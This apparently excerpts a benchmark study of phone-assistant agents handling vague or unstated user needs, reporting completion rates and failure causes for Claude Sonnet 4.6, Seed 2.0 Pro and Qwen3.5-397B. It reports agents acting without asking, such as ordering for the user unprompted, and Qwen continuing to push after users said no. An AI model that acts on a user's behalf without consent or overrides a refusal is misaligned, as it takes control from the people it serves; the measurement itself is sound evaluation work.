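In 86 tasks, the user made a vague request such as "order lunch for me today". Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, completed 44.2 percent of these, compared with 94.4 percent of the easier tasks with explicit instructions. It asked only 0.4 questions per task on average. Of its 48 failures, 32 came from too little clarification, 13 from satisfying only some of the user's preferences, and only two from trouble operating the app.

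Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions but completed only about 30 percent of the tasks, so, as in MobileWorld, asking more was not enough by itself.

In another 64 tasks, the user made no request. For example, the user arrives at the office in the morning, and the agent can order coffee, offer to order it or do nothing. Claude failed 20 of these tasks. In 12 it intervened when it should not have, and in four it did nothing when it should have helped. So in both groups of tasks, Claude failed mostly by acting too readily.

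Qwen3.5-397B more often made the opposite mistake, failing to act when the user would have wanted help. It acted in only 31.8 percent of those cases, but stayed silent in 73.7 percent of the cases where it should have. Although this model was more cautious, it kept trying in a quarter of the cases where the user said no.
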